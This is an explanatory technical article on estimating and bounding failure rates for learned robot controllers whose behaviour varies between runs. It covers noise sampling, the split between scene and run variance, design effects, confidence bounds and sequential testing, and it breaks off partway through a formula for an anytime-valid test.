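# Estimating failure rates for learned robot controllers whose behaviour varies between runs

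## What does a failure rate mean when the same robot can act differently each time?

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings and instructions into motion. In a learned controller, which researchers call a policy, this program is a neural network trained on recorded examples, most often demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large learned controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a starting scene. A controller's failure rate is the probability that a run fails in a specified way under specified operating conditions, meaning the mix of scenes the robot meets in use.

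Many current controllers draw random numbers whenever they compute a movement, so the same arm facing the same table can shelve a cup on one attempt and knock it over on the next. A failure rate is the natural way to describe such a robot, but robots that behave very differently can have the same failure rate and need different tests and repairs.

### How a generative controller produces a movement

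A generative controller samples its actions from a learned distribution instead of computing a single answer, because the demonstrations it learns from rarely agree. If half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a network that learned the average path would drive into the obstacle, while one that learned the distribution will usually produce one route or the other.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) describes how large controllers usually produce a movement. The controller takes in camera images, the robot's joint state and the instruction. It then draws Gaussian noise, with one random number for each action dimension at each time step of the movement, and a network turns that noise into the movement.

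The commonest recent method is flow matching. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, write it compactly. Training blends a demonstrated movement $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and teaches the network to predict the direction $\epsilon - x_0$ from the blend. At run time the controller starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted direction until $t=0$, where a usable movement remains. Diffusion, the older relative, trains a network to predict the noise in a corrupted movement and removes it over a series of denoising steps; *VLS* (2026) sets out the two methods side by side.

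In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), the controller turns noise into a movement 50 time steps long in ten steps of computation. The robot executes the first five time steps, then takes new images, draws new noise and repeats. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran a VLA called π0.5 on a low-cost arm and executed all 50 time steps before each new draw. A successful run took about 17 seconds, so its outcome depended on nine or ten separate draws.

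The noise sample a controller draws can affect the outcome of a run. Lee and colleagues fed 64 noise samples to three vision-language-action models under 120 combinations of image and instruction. Each sample tended to push the arm in the same direction whatever the scene, and that direction closely followed the sample's average over time. Even a slight bias can topple a stack of cubes. The next camera image then shows a table unlike those in the demonstrations, and the error grows.

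Some samplers also add fresh noise at every denoising step. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) point out in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that with the deterministic samplers that are now standard, the initial noise is the only randomness inside the controller. Changing the sampler can therefore change the failure rate, so the rate applies to a controller with particular sampler settings.

### Where the variation comes from

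Sensors and computing delays cause variation between runs, as does the controller's own sampling. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI* that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors run at different rates, with different noise and delay. They add that the world keeps moving while the computer works, so a sensible target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. In Cowling's tests, π0.5 stalled the arm for about 0.17 seconds at each new movement, and the length of such a pause can vary even without random sampling.

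Contact also adds uncertainty. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or exact point of contact unknown. A gripper that closes slightly to one side may hold the object or knock it away.

The scene can also change between runs, including where the objects lie, what the instruction is, who is nearby and how the room is lit. Lighting alone can affect whether a robot moves at all. Cowling tested five trained copies of one diffusion controller in a dim room and a bright one. The arm started moving in 2 of 50 dim runs and 16 of 50 bright ones.

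Retraining adds a different kind of variation because it changes the controller itself, not just its behaviour from run to run. Training also uses random numbers, which are determined by a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Cowling trained SmolVLA, a compact VLA, four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the seed. The four versions failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten runs each, a spread too wide to be explained by chance. A measured failure rate describes one set of trained weights, so a retrained version needs its own measurement.

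### From one scene to an overall rate

Write $p(s)$ for the probability that a run fails when it starts in scene $s$. It covers everything that can still vary once the scene is set: the controller's noise, the sensors, the timing and the contacts. The overall failure rate is the average of $p(s)$ over the operating conditions,

$$p = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s),$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of runs that start in scene $s$. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, build a benchmark on the same structure, with success in place of failure. Their scenes are IKEA shelves with randomly chosen doors and drawers, and every layout carries equal weight.

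Real use seldom weights scenes equally, and the weights matter as much as the robot. Take a controller that fails in 1% of bright scenes and 20% of dim ones. Where a tenth of its runs are dim, the overall rate is 2.9%; where half are dim, it is 10.5%. (The same arithmetic applies when conditions shift after deployment.)

Testers choose how much detail to include in $s$. If $s$ specified the friction of every surface, the delay of every image and every random draw, it would determine the outcome, and $p(s)$ would always be 0 or 1. In practice, a scene includes only the conditions a tester can reproduce. Two laboratories that record their scenes in different detail can disagree about how random a robot is and still agree on its overall failure rate.

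### Two robots with a 5% failure rate

Suppose a controller fails in 5% of runs. At one extreme, spread failure, every scene has a failure probability of $p(s) = 0.05$. At the other, concentrated failure, the controller always fails in one scene out of 20 and never fails in the rest. Spread failure would be an occasional nuisance in every household, whereas concentrated failure would leave most households with no faults and a few with a robot that cannot do the job.

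Running the robot once in each of many randomly chosen scenes cannot distinguish the two cases, because each run fails with probability 0.05 in both. This way of testing is common. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for example, the operator resets and randomises the scene before each real-world run, and the analysis treats every run on a task as an independent draw with a single success probability. This is a sound way to estimate the average failure rate, but it doesn't show how $p(s)$ varies from scene to scene.

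Repeating runs in the same scene does separate them, at a price. Gläßer and colleagues split the variance of an estimated rate into two parts. With $K$ scenes and $J$ runs in each, and one task per scene, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/J}{K},$$

where the first term measures how much scenes differ in difficulty and the second how much runs vary within a scene. More repeats shrink only the second term. Applied to the two 5% robots and a budget of 100 runs, the formula and some elementary probability give the following.

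| | Spread failure | Concentrated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 100 scenes run once each | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error, 5 scenes run 20 times each | 2.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Chance that 5 scenes run 20 times each show no failure at all | 0.6% | 77% |
| Chance that a failed run fails again in the same scene | 5% | 100% |

The third row is the most worrying. A team that tests repeatedly in five familiar scenes will, three times out of four, record no failures in a hundred runs, even if the robot always fails in one scene out of twenty. For a fixed number of runs, testing in more scenes gives a better estimate of the overall rate. To find out which kind of failure the robot has, the tester should rerun the scenes where it failed.

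The repairs also differ. Sampling again helps with spread failure. If the robot notices that it has failed, and the failure hasn't changed the scene, a second attempt reduces the failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. The controller can also generate several candidate movements and pick one. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports large gains from taking the best of as few as five samples, which is evidence that the controller can often produce a good movement that a single sample misses. The system still has to recognise the good movement, and *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that extra samples help only if it can.

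None of this helps in a scene where the controller always fails. Sampling again from the same controller may only produce variations of the same mistake, according to *RL²-VLA* (2026). Remedies include new demonstrations, a better camera angle, and a rule that keeps the robot out of such scenes. Römer and colleagues decide which demonstrations to collect by training several copies of a controller and finding the tasks and starting scenes where the copies disagree. Disagreement is a sign of gaps in what the controller has learned, rather than harmless variation in its behaviour. On three real tasks, with the number of demonstrations held fixed, collecting them where disagreement was highest raised average success from 39% to 47%.

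Real robots mix the two patterns, and published results often don't make clear how much of each is present. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the winning controller from a contest in simulated household chores, with ten varied starts per task. In about half of the tasks, the scores clustered near complete success or complete failure. The researchers suspect that the layout of the scenes is the cause. They may be right, but with only one run from each start, chance would produce much the same scores. Repeated runs in the same scene would help separate the two explanations, and when Cowling made such repeats, a third of the outcomes changed.

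### Fixing the seed

An engineer can remove this randomness by fixing the seed, so that the controller draws the same noise in the same order every time. This is useful for debugging, because the engineer can then replay and study a failure in a simulator, but it does not make the robot safer.

If a controller fails in a scene for one noise sequence in twenty, fixing the seed makes it use the same sequence on every run, so it either always succeeds or always fails in that scene. Across many such scenes, with a seed chosen without knowing the outcomes, the controller will on average fail every run in one scene out of twenty, rather than one run out of twenty in every scene. The expected failure rate is the same in both cases.

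Fixing the random seeds doesn't guarantee repeatable results. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the contest winner with its official weights and seeds, the scores on three tasks changed by more than 27%. They suspect the cause is the simulator, which may render light and shadow slightly differently each time. On a physical robot, a seed doesn't control friction or camera noise.

A particular noise draw can be better than average. Patil and colleagues searched for one by reusing a single block of noise at every step of a run. In a simulated cube-picking task, 400 such blocks gave success rates from about 5% to nearly 100%. On a real arm, their search raised the success rate for cube picking from 80% to 98% in 50 fresh runs, but it also found a block that succeeded in only 2 of 50 runs. The improvement came from searching for a good block and then checking it on new runs, and fixing a block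 without testing it could have produced the bad one.

A controller with no randomness still needs a failure rate, because the circumstances it runs in vary. Lee and colleagues replaced the noise in π0.5 with zeros and tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, where it failed in 4.3% of 2,000 runs. Patil and colleagues tested fixed noise on real hardware, where 32% of banana picks and 12% of piston assemblies failed even with their best choice of noise. A deterministic controller's failure rate is the share of circumstances that lead to failure, weighted by how often each occurs.

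### Which failure, and per what?

Everything so far holds for any event a tester can define, so the definition needs care. A task failure means the robot did not complete the task. A dangerous failure means it behaved in a way that could injure someone or damage property. Neither implies the other. In 282 of the 877 failed runs in Cowling's study, the arm never started, which is a task failure but not a dangerous one. In 48 others, the arm collided with the basket, the table or a camera.

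A successful run can also be dangerous. Many benchmarks score only the final positions of the objects, so a robot that drops a knife while making a salad can still get a perfect score. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen tabletop controllers with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18–28% of simulated runs, and on a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.9% of all runs completed the task but violated its safety requirement. These figures are not injury rates. The rules in *SafeVLA-Bench* cover pressing too hard or disturbing a nearby object, and most such events would hurt nobody. But the figures do show that one minus the success rate can't be used as a measure of danger, since it includes runs where the arm just freezes and excludes runs where the robot drops a knife but finishes the task.

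The unit matters as well. Researchers count failures per run, while functional safety standards use PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. For failures that occur during runs, the conversion is

$$\text{failures per hour} = p \times \text{runs per hour},$$

and the second factor has nothing to do with the quality of the controller. Cowling's successful runs with π0.5 took about 17 seconds, and resetting the table took another 20. At that pace an arm makes some 97 runs an hour, and a 5% rate per run means almost five failures every hour. A household robot with the same 5% rate and one request an hour would fail about once in 20 hours. A per-hour figure also has to include what happens between runs, when an idle arm can still drop what it is holding or move while someone reaches past it, and a test that stops the clock at the end of each run never records those events.

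## How much do results change when the same test is repeated?

When engineers test one controller twice in the same scenes, with 50 runs each time, the two success rates can easily differ by ten percentage points. Sampling error alone is enough to explain a gap that large, and it shrinks with more runs. But more runs in the same scenes do not reduce the error from testing in too few scenes or on too few days.

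### Ten repeats of one test

In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T-N1.5, a VLA designed for humanoid robots, on moving an object from a cabinet to the counter in RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. They held five scenes fixed, let the controller draw fresh noise on every run, and repeated the whole test ten times at each of six test sizes. They did this for two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), from epochs 20 and 80 of training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

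The table compares their results with the spread expected from binomial sampling. If each of $n$ runs succeeds independently with probability $p$, the measured rate has a standard deviation (SD) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| Runs per scene (total) | Epoch 20: mean success (lowest–highest) | Observed SD | Binomial SD | Epoch 80: mean success (lowest–highest) | Observed SD | Binomial SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
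| 10 (50) | 38.2% (34–42) | 2.2 | 6.9 | 20.6% (12–28) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 20 (100) | 38.5% (36–40) | 1.2 | 4.9 | 20.8% (15–25) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 30 (150) | 39.1% (37.3–40) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 21.7% (19.3–25.3) | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 (200) | 38.6% (36.5–40) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 19.9% (16–22) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 50 (250) | 39.0% (37.6–40) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 20.0% (17.2–23.2) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 (500) | 38.4% (37–39.6) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 21.2% (19.6–22.6) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

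In every row the observed spread is smaller than the binomial prediction. The binomial formula applies to runs that each start in a new random scene, so it includes differences in difficulty between scenes. These tests reused the same five scenes, which left only the variation within each scene. At epoch 20, the success rate was just under 40% and never exceeded 40% in tests of 100 runs or more. The most likely explanation is that the controller nearly always succeeded in two of the scenes and nearly always failed in the other three. Judging by the squared SDs, variation within scenes made up about a tenth of the binomial variance at epoch 20 and a little under half at epoch 80.

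Yang and colleagues conclude that more trials alone cannot fully control the randomness, but their own numbers don't support this as a statistical claim. Ten times as many runs should cut the SD by a factor of about 3.2. It fell by a factor of 2.8 at epoch 20 and 4.8 at epoch 80, and both are compatible with 3.2 because an SD estimated from ten repeats is itself uncertain by about a quarter. The SD shows no sign of levelling off. The fluctuations of 2–3 points that remain at 100 runs per scene are the gap between the best and worst of ten results, which is normally about three SDs. The claim is fair as a practical point, though, because testing at that size takes 4,000 runs across the benchmark's eight tasks, and halving the spread again would take 16,000.

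The same noise can inflate a published score. In their main comparisons, the researchers test each model at 15 checkpoints and report the best result. If all 15 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 points, the best score would overstate the true rate by about 5 points.

### Differences that come from nothing

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports reruns of a block-stacking test with the controller's weights unchanged. One rerun scored 35 out of 64 against 26, an apparent improvement of 14 percentage points. With a new gripper threshold, the controller scored 36 against 23, an improvement of 20 percentage points. A significance test distinguished the two cases (p = 0.16 for the rerun, 0.024 for the new threshold), but the success rates alone would have given a reader little reason to trust one improvement and not the other.

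Results also vary between repeated tests on real robots, where samples are smaller. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested each trained checkpoint in two sessions. One controller opened a drawer in 2 of 10 runs in one session and 5 of 10 in the other, a difference that chance easily explains. Yet the paper reports that controller's average success rate over four tasks as 64.0% ± 0.7, where 0.7 is the standard deviation of only two session averages that happened to be close. With this many runs per session, chance alone could change each session's average by around 5 points.

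### An effect that shrank on replication

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) asked whether controllers that cope with six kinds of disturbance separately also cope with all six at once. In simulation, they ran each controller from 400 starting configurations, once under each disturbance alone and once under all six together. They measured the effect of combining disturbances as the success rate under all six minus the share of configurations in which the controller had succeeded under every disturbance alone. For π0.5 at medium severity, the effect was −7.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.5 to −0.5. When they repeated the evaluation with the same configurations and a new random seed, the effect was −3.0 points.

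The effect is the difference between two counts. In the original test, 81 configurations succeeded under each disturbance alone but failed under the combination, while 53 did the opposite. In the repeat, the counts were 74 and 62. Each count changed by less than ten, but both changes moved the effect towards zero. The original interval implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a shift of 4 points is unremarkable. Effects whose intervals only just exclude zero tend to shrink when the test is repeated, because chance error often inflated the original estimate. An effect of +5.5 points for SmolVLA was also no longer significant in the repeat, while several larger effects were.

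Sawada and Kasahara argue that the controllers' randomness alone does not explain the two counts, because they stayed similar. This doesn't follow, since a purely random process also produces stable counts. If two coins are tossed together a hundred times, they will disagree about fifty times, and repeating the hundred tosses will give a similar count. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT support the argument better, because this controller does not use random sampling, yet its outcome changed in 27% of configurations at the same severity.

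### What 1,000 runs are worth

Suppose a tester draws $N$ scenes at random from the operating conditions and runs the controller $m$ times in each. With $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance between scenes and $\sigma_w^2$ for the average variance within them, the formula that Gläßer and colleagues use becomes

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}.$$

Each run either fails or doesn't, so the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the share of that total that lies between scenes, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Substituting $\sigma_b^2 = \rho\,p(1-p)$ and $\sigma_w^2 = (1-\rho)\,p(1-p)$ gives

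$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction is the variance for $Nm$ independent runs. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repeating runs in the same scenes increases this variance. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) traces the design effect to the statistician Leslie Kish and describes its later use in trials that randomise whole groups instead of individuals.

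With 50 scenes, 20 runs in each and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, so 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 208 independent ones. For a controller with a 5% failure rate, the standard error is 1.5 points instead of 0.7. (Confidence bounds designed for independent runs will be too narrow by the same proportion.)

Few robot studies report $\rho$, but some results allow a rough estimate. Cowling tested the same checkpoints twice on the same ten object placements. Excluding pairs of tests with no successes, a success followed a success in 39 of 56 cases and followed a failure in 23 of 44. This gives a correlation of about 0.18, part of which may reflect differences between checkpoints. In the GR00T experiment, the between-scene share was roughly 0.9 at epoch 20 and 0.55 at epoch 80. Higher values are plausible there because the RoboCasa scenes had different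 kitchens and objects, whereas Cowling's placements differed only in object position. But the two GR00T checkpoints gave very different values on identical scenes, so a tester can't assume that another controller's $\rho$ applies to their own.

This dependence also arises when a robot does one job after another with no reset, as in the simulated factory tasks described in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). Each job starts from the state the last one left, so counting the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit or modelling the dependence.

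A published error bar may not account for variation between scenes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluates every controller three times with three seeds, but always on the same set of scene configurations. The spread between the three results reflects randomness in the simulator and the controller, but not how much the rate would change with a different set of scenes.

### More scenes or more repeats

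The table shows how much a tester gains by adding scenes instead of repeats, for $\rho = 0.2$ and a true failure rate of 5%.

| Test design | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenes, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 200 scenes, 5 runs each | 556 | 0.9 points |
| 50 scenes, 20 runs each | 208 | 1.5 points |
| 50 scenes, 40 runs each | 227 | 1.4 points |
| 10 scenes, 100 runs each | 48 | 3.1 points |

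Doubling the repeats in 50 scenes from 20 to 40 per scene takes another 1,000 runs but adds only as much information as 19 independent runs. The 50 scenes cannot provide more information than $N/\rho = 250$ independent runs, however many times each is repeated.

Repeating runs on the same scene makes more sense when new scenes take a long time to prepare. If preparing a scene takes $C$ times as long as one run, the most efficient number of runs per scene is $\sqrt{C(1-\rho)/\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $C = 4$, the best number is four. In a simulator, a new scene may take no longer to set up than a new seed, which favours one run per scene. On a real table, the operator has to put the objects back after every run anyway, so a new layout often takes little extra time.

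One run per scene gives no estimate of $\rho$. Two runs in each of 500 scenes would allow an estimate, and at $\rho = 0.2$ those 1,000 runs would still measure the failure rate as precisely as 833 independent runs.

### Testing two controllers in the same scenes

Differences between scenes make a failure rate harder to estimate, but they can make a comparison easier. If two controllers both start from each of $n$ scenes, a hard scene counts against both. When their failure rates are equal, the variance of the measured difference is

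$$\frac{2p(1-p)(1-r)}{n},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their outcomes in the same scene. At $r = 0.2$, this paired design saves a fifth of the runs that separate random scenes would need. At $r = 0.9$, it saves nine-tenths.

The standard test for paired successes and failures is McNemar's, which uses only the scenes where one controller succeeds and the other fails. If the controllers are equally good, each such scene is equally likely to favour either one. The new gripper threshold did better in 21 of these scenes and worse in 8, and under that assumption a split at least that uneven would occur 2.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues used the same test on 600 pairs of runs to compare ordinary GR00T, which succeeded in 71.7% of runs, with a version that received extra information about 3D shape, which succeeded in 69.7%. They found no significant difference (p = 0.40).

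McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but those 600 pairs came from only 40 kitchen scenes with 15 runs in each. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) handles this better by using the layout as the unit of analysis. In its real-robot tests, every controller made three runs from each layout with matched noise. Its 420 runs therefore count as 28 matched blocks, which better reflects how much independent evidence they provide.

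In simulation, testers usually match scenes by sharing seeds, which helps only if the same seed reproduces the same scene. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* reports that in its unchanged reruns, between 29 and 37 of the 64 paired outcomes differed, about as many as in unrelated runs, so the pairing gained nothing. An audit found that paired runs with the same seed had started with different camera images, but did not isolate the cause. Testers can check for this problem by running one controller twice with the same seeds before comparing it with another. Sharing the seed for the controller's own noise is less certain to help, because two networks may turn the same noise into different movements.

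### Blind tests and drift between sessions

Physical conditions change between sessions, sometimes enough to affect results more than any other factor. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that one controller for a shirt-folding robot succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same arrangements, although it had never failed before from two of them. Because the team had recorded the arrangements, they could suspect the changes to the room rather than the choice of arrangements.

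A test run in one afternoon can't reveal how much results vary between sessions. This variation adds a third term to the variance formula, the variance between sessions divided by the number of sessions. Running more scenes or more repeats on the same day won't reduce this term.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended comparing controllers by alternating them within one session and hiding from the evaluator which one was running. They also advised writing down the success criteria beforehand. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table, two judged the run a failure and one a success. An evaluator who knows which controller is new could easily judge such runs in its favour.

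The Toyota Research Institute applied these methods on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The study compared diffusion controllers trained on many tasks with controllers trained on one, using 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Evaluators grouped the real runs by starting arrangement. Within each group, every controller ran once, in random order, and the evaluator did not know which controller was running. After each run, the evaluator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

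Similar procedures now appear in many robot studies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) ran competing models back to back in random order, citing network delays, motor wear and changing light. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) uses a computer to choose which anonymous controller to test next and schedules breaks to reduce operator fatigue. *Mulligan* (2026) trained cable-routing controllers over several rounds and tested all 15 together at the end so that drift between rounds would not distort the comparison. *RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks instead of using standard scenes. Each evaluator compares two controllers double-blind, and the combined results produce a ranking.

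Alternating the controllers helps to rank them, but it doesn't make either one's measured failure rate more accurate. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) explains that the method spreads drift about equally over everything under test. On a badly lit day, both controllers may fail more often while the difference between them stays the same. Estimating the failure rate itself requires testing on several days, in the range of conditions the robot will meet.

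Even careful comparisons can miss large differences between controllers. Toyota used 50 real runs per controller for each task and condition. When success rates are near 50%, the true gap must be about 28 percentage points for an unpaired test of that size to detect it four times out of five. With the 200 runs used in simulation, the gap must still be 14 points. In normal simulated conditions, the fine-tuned multitask controller was measurably better on only 3 of the 16 tasks included in its earlier training, although its advantage was clear when the researchers pooled the tasks. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

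Each Toyota interval also describes a single trained checkpoint, so it leaves out the randomness of training. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), researchers trained two designs five times each. Success rates in simulation ranged from 77.2% to 80.0% for the first design and from 75.5% to 79.0% for the second. The ranges overlap, but the first design scored higher at every seed, by 1.1 points on average. The standard error of that difference is 0.2 points when the runs are paired by seed and 0.9 when they are not. The first design's advantage is therefore fairly secure, but the success rate of the next trained copy of either design remains uncertain by a point or two.

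## How many runs does a safety claim need?

A tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. No analysis of the run outcomes alone can lower that number. The runs must be independent and start in scenes drawn from the operating conditions, so repeated runs in the same few scenes count for less.

### From a count of failures to an upper bound

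Suppose a controller fails in $k$ of $n$ runs. The measured failure rate is $k/n$, but a safety claim needs a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. It rules out every failure rate that would make so few failures improbable. For 95% confidence, the upper bound $p_U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

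The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate is $p_U$. At any higher rate, that probability is below 5%. The bound falls below the true rate only when a test produces unusually few failures, which happens in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate is.

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$ and

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

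Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule also applies to time, so $T$ hours without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about $3/T$ per hour.

The table shows how many runs each claim needs at 95% confidence. The last column is for one arm working 24 hours a day at 97 runs an hour, the pace of Cowling's tests with π0.5.

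| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Arm time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 3 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 | 31 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 | 13 days |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | 3.5 years |

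One failure increases the number of runs needed by 58%, and two failures more than double it. A tester who has no time for more runs has to make a weaker claim, because one failure in 299 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%.

A failure-free test is also hard to pass. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5% is twice as good as the "below 1 in 100" claim requires, but it will complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows up to three failures in 773 runs supports the same claim, and this controller would pass it about 46% of the time. Developers who want to be confident of passing therefore need either a controller several times better than the claim requires or a much longer test.

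A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of a low failure rate. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the usual two-sided 95% interval for the success rate has a lower end of $0.025^{1/20}$, or 83.2%, so the data are compatible with a robot that fails about one run in six. A one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% on the side that matters for safety, gives 86.1%.

The same formula works for dangerous failures, provided the evaluators looked for them in every run, including the successful ones.

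### Bounds for controllers trained on demonstrations

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, applied bounds of this kind to imitation-learned controllers. Because failures come in whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually right more than 95% of the time, so it is slightly looser than necessary. Vincent and colleagues correct this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes their bound right exactly 95% of the time and as tight as a valid bound can be. Setting the random number to zero gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The drawback of their method is that two analysts with the same data will get slightly different bounds.

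The hardware test used a diffusion controller that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. The controller ran 50 times in each of two new settings. It succeeded 4 times with another red object in view and 38 times without one. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson formula gives 2.8% and 64.0% for the same counts, so the refinement made little difference here. A user who needs 60% success could accept the second setting, but the result is weak as a safety claim because it shows only that the controller fails in fewer than 36% of runs.

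The researchers also tested whether their bounds hold as often as they should. For each of five simulated tasks, they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 runs, and between 90 and 97 of them held, depending on the task. In the same simulations, changing the object's colour made the controller much worse at picking up a can but not at lifting a cube. Few people would have predicted that difference, which is a good reason to test in the actual operating conditions instead of arguing from similar ones.

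Some evaluators give each run a score instead of a pass or fail. For these scores, Vincent and colleagues bound the entire distribution at once by assuming that the share of runs below any given score could be higher than observed by a fixed margin. With 50 runs, that margin is about 17 percentage points, so even if none of the 50 had a terrible score, up to about 17% of future runs could still have one under this bound. Counting terrible runs directly gives a limit of 5.8%. The method is a poor choice for rare events because its margin must be wide enough to cover every score threshold at once.

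### Stopping at a good moment

The bounds above assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. One run fails, so the tester extends the test to 473 runs, the number in the table for one failure. Each number is correct on its own, but a controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. If the tester would also extend to 628 runs after a second failure, the probability rises to 9.3%. If the tester keeps extending the test after every failure, this controller will eventually pass.

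Restarting the count after each failure is worse. A controller with a 1% failure rate will take about 1,900 runs on average to produce 299 successes in a row, and a report of only that streak would show no failures.

A retrained controller needs its own test record, but testing many versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions in turn, each with 299 runs, and retraining never improves on the 1% failure rate. The probability that at least one version passes with no failures is 64%. A fair report has to include the versions that failed, or use a stricter limit for each version.

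Comparisons between controllers have the same problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated an evaluator who repeatedly applies Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, as results arrive. The evaluator declared a difference between equally good controllers more often than the test's nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

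### Tests that allow early stopping

Their remedy, called STEP, accounts for checking the results repeatedly. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of runs and an overall error limit, such as 5%. STEP divides the limit equally over the runs, so a maximum of 500 runs allows 0.01 percentage points of error per check. For each possible pair of success counts, it computes the probability that two equally good controllers would reach that pair without the test having stopped earlier. It then marks as many pairs as possible as grounds for stopping without exceeding the error allowed so far. All of this happens before the first run, so during testing the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

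In a towel-folding test on a real two-armed robot, one version of a controller succeeded in 56% of its 50 runs and another in 92% of its 50. STEP would have stopped after 19 runs per version, or after 23 if the evaluator had set the maximum at 500. The team used five starting arrangements ten times each, so the result applies to those arrangements. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. A VLA called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 runs, and in 59% of another 100 in which distracting objects were more common. Neither STEP nor the older sequential methods detected a difference. If the true rates matched the measured ones, the evaluator would need to allow about 500 runs in each condition to detect it.

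Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per controller out of a possible 1,500. Two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578.

STEP needs a maximum number of runs. Anytime-valid tests do without one, and the evaluator can stop or continue at any point. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. An evidence score $X$ starts at 1. After the $n$th pair of runs, in which the old controller earns a result $r_{0,n}$ and the new one $r_{1,n}$, both between 0 and 1, the score becomes

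$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\bigr].$$
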